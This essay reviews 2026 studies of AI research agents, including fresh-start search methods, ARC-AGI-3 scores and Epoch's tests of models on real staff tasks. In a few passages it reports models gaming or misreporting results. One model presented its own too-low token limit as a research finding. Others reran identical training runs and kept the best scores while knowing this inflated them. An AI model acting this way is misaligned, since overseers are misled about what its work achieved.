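Even with a reliable score, an agent that proposes and tests solutions can keep returning to similar ones. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) compared separate runs of the same agent on the same task. The runs often leveled off at quite different scores, and considerable extra computation did not close the gap. The candidate solutions within a run also tended to work in similar ways, as if the agent had settled into what Papailiopoulos calls an "idea basin".

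The remedy is to split the agent from time to time into parallel copies, each of which keeps the files produced so far but starts a new conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the highest-scoring copy. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this method's average score was 66% higher than that of a single run and 44% higher than that of best-of-N, with equal computation. These figures imply that best-of-N beat the single run by only about 15%, so most of the gain came from combining fresh starts with the best work so far rather than from extra attempts alone.

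*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found a similar plateau whether one agent ran for longer, several ran in parallel, or parallel agents built on each other's work. As their history grew, the agents made fewer and smaller changes. Zaharia's method discards more than Papailiopoulos's, including the record of earlier candidates, and restarts from only the best candidate. On four tasks, it improved results by up to 39% over one agent and up to 15% over parallel agents.

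These results weaken the case for having a model search in its own written reasoning, where its failed attempts stay in its context. In these long runs, having old attempts in context seems to have led the agents to keep trying similar things.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes fairly close to the experiment Lunt proposed. Its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People could solve all of the games. Leading models scored under 1% in March but improved quickly.

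| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from Fortune (2026), and the score for Fable 5.2 is from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize verified the perfect score in November.

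An analysis by MindStudio, a software company, suggests that the adapted setup for OpenAI's models preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next. If so, much of the difference between 63% and 99.9% may come from the model remembering what it had tried and concluded. Remembering and forgetting may both help, but in different tasks, because a rule learned early in a small game stays true, while the history of a long research project may consist mostly of variations on one idea.

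In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so trying every action until something works would not explain these scores. Lunt's earlier claim that language models "can't help you" outside their training data now looks wrong for games of this size. But Lunt had much larger games in mind, and developers could have trained their models on games like these after March.

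The models' design may also have changed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". If that is accurate, a leading model already runs some of its layers repeatedly. Lunt thought that models needed to move away from the standard design, but that loops alone would not be enough.

Language models still have trouble with longer games. In the card game Slay the Spire, an early choice can matter hours later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026, where top players win about 95%, so familiarity with the original game doesn't fully explain the models' success.

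### Work that no program can score

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on work that people have to judge, unlike a game, which eventually has a clear result. It gave them 11 tasks based on what its own staff do, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

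In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who considered other explanations would probably have checked the limit first.

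Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

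The rule of one attempt per task does not fully explain the reliance on first attempts, because a model with its own workspace could have drafted several versions and submitted the best.

One model also seems to have reused ideas in a research project that did have a score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training language models, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours. They compared the results with the improvement from a recently published method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for its method's slower training, and seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

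When both models were making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. The runs differed only by chance, so there were no real alternatives to compare, even though the procedure resembles best-of-N. If a useless method is measured ten times, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The models' reasoning shows they knew that keeping the best scores would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

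*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment in which agents could influence each other. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies on topics chosen by people, and exchanged messages. The agents reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than people's.

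Some experienced users are more impressed. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and in one attempt it produced a video with a twist ending. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the result to be at about the level of a human expert, though he found the model well behind people in other areas. One success chosen to show off a model is weaker evidence than Epoch's graded tasks, but it counts against the claim that models never do good creative work without an automatic check. Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

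### Three explanations for the gap

A missing habit of search would explain much of this, since models that stop at a first draft or rerun the same experiment are not generating real alternatives. Papailiopoulos and Zaharia found that forcing fresh starts helps, even with the same underlying model. But their methods use a score to choose what to keep, so their results don't show that more drafts would improve a research plan or a chart.

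If models have weak judgment, extra drafts will add little. Models' preference for their own output over better human work supports this explanation, as do the near-chance results in TASTE. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also mention other analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of experts. The weakness may therefore not be general or lasting.

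*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found evidence for both explanations. 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning training produced a narrow set of similar ideas. Reasoning models ranged more widely, which suggests that they search more, but no model suggested, unprompted, that an effect might not exist. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, so a program that used AI judges to choose among the ideas would often choose differently from an expert.

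Training could cause both faults. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a model no practice at choosing a question or recognizing an interesting result. Evans trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their judgments up to 27% better than leading models. It came close to the consistency of human reviewers, so training can correct at least part of the weakness in judgment.

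Owen and Bye's experiment suggests that models also have trouble carrying out an idea once they have it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorized the published method, built only part of it and fell short of the original result. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that computing power is not the main limit on research agents.

Experts could help separate these explanations by choosing the best of ten drafts that a model had written for the same task. If their choice were much better than the model's own, the main problem would be the model's poor judgment. If all ten drafts were poor or nearly alike, the problem would be how the model generates ideas or carries them out.

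Expert ratings are also biased training data. Evans found that scientists preferred ideas similar to their own and cared more about an idea's chance of being right than its novelty. A critic trained on such ratings might reject the unlikely connections that Gwern's loop was supposed to find.
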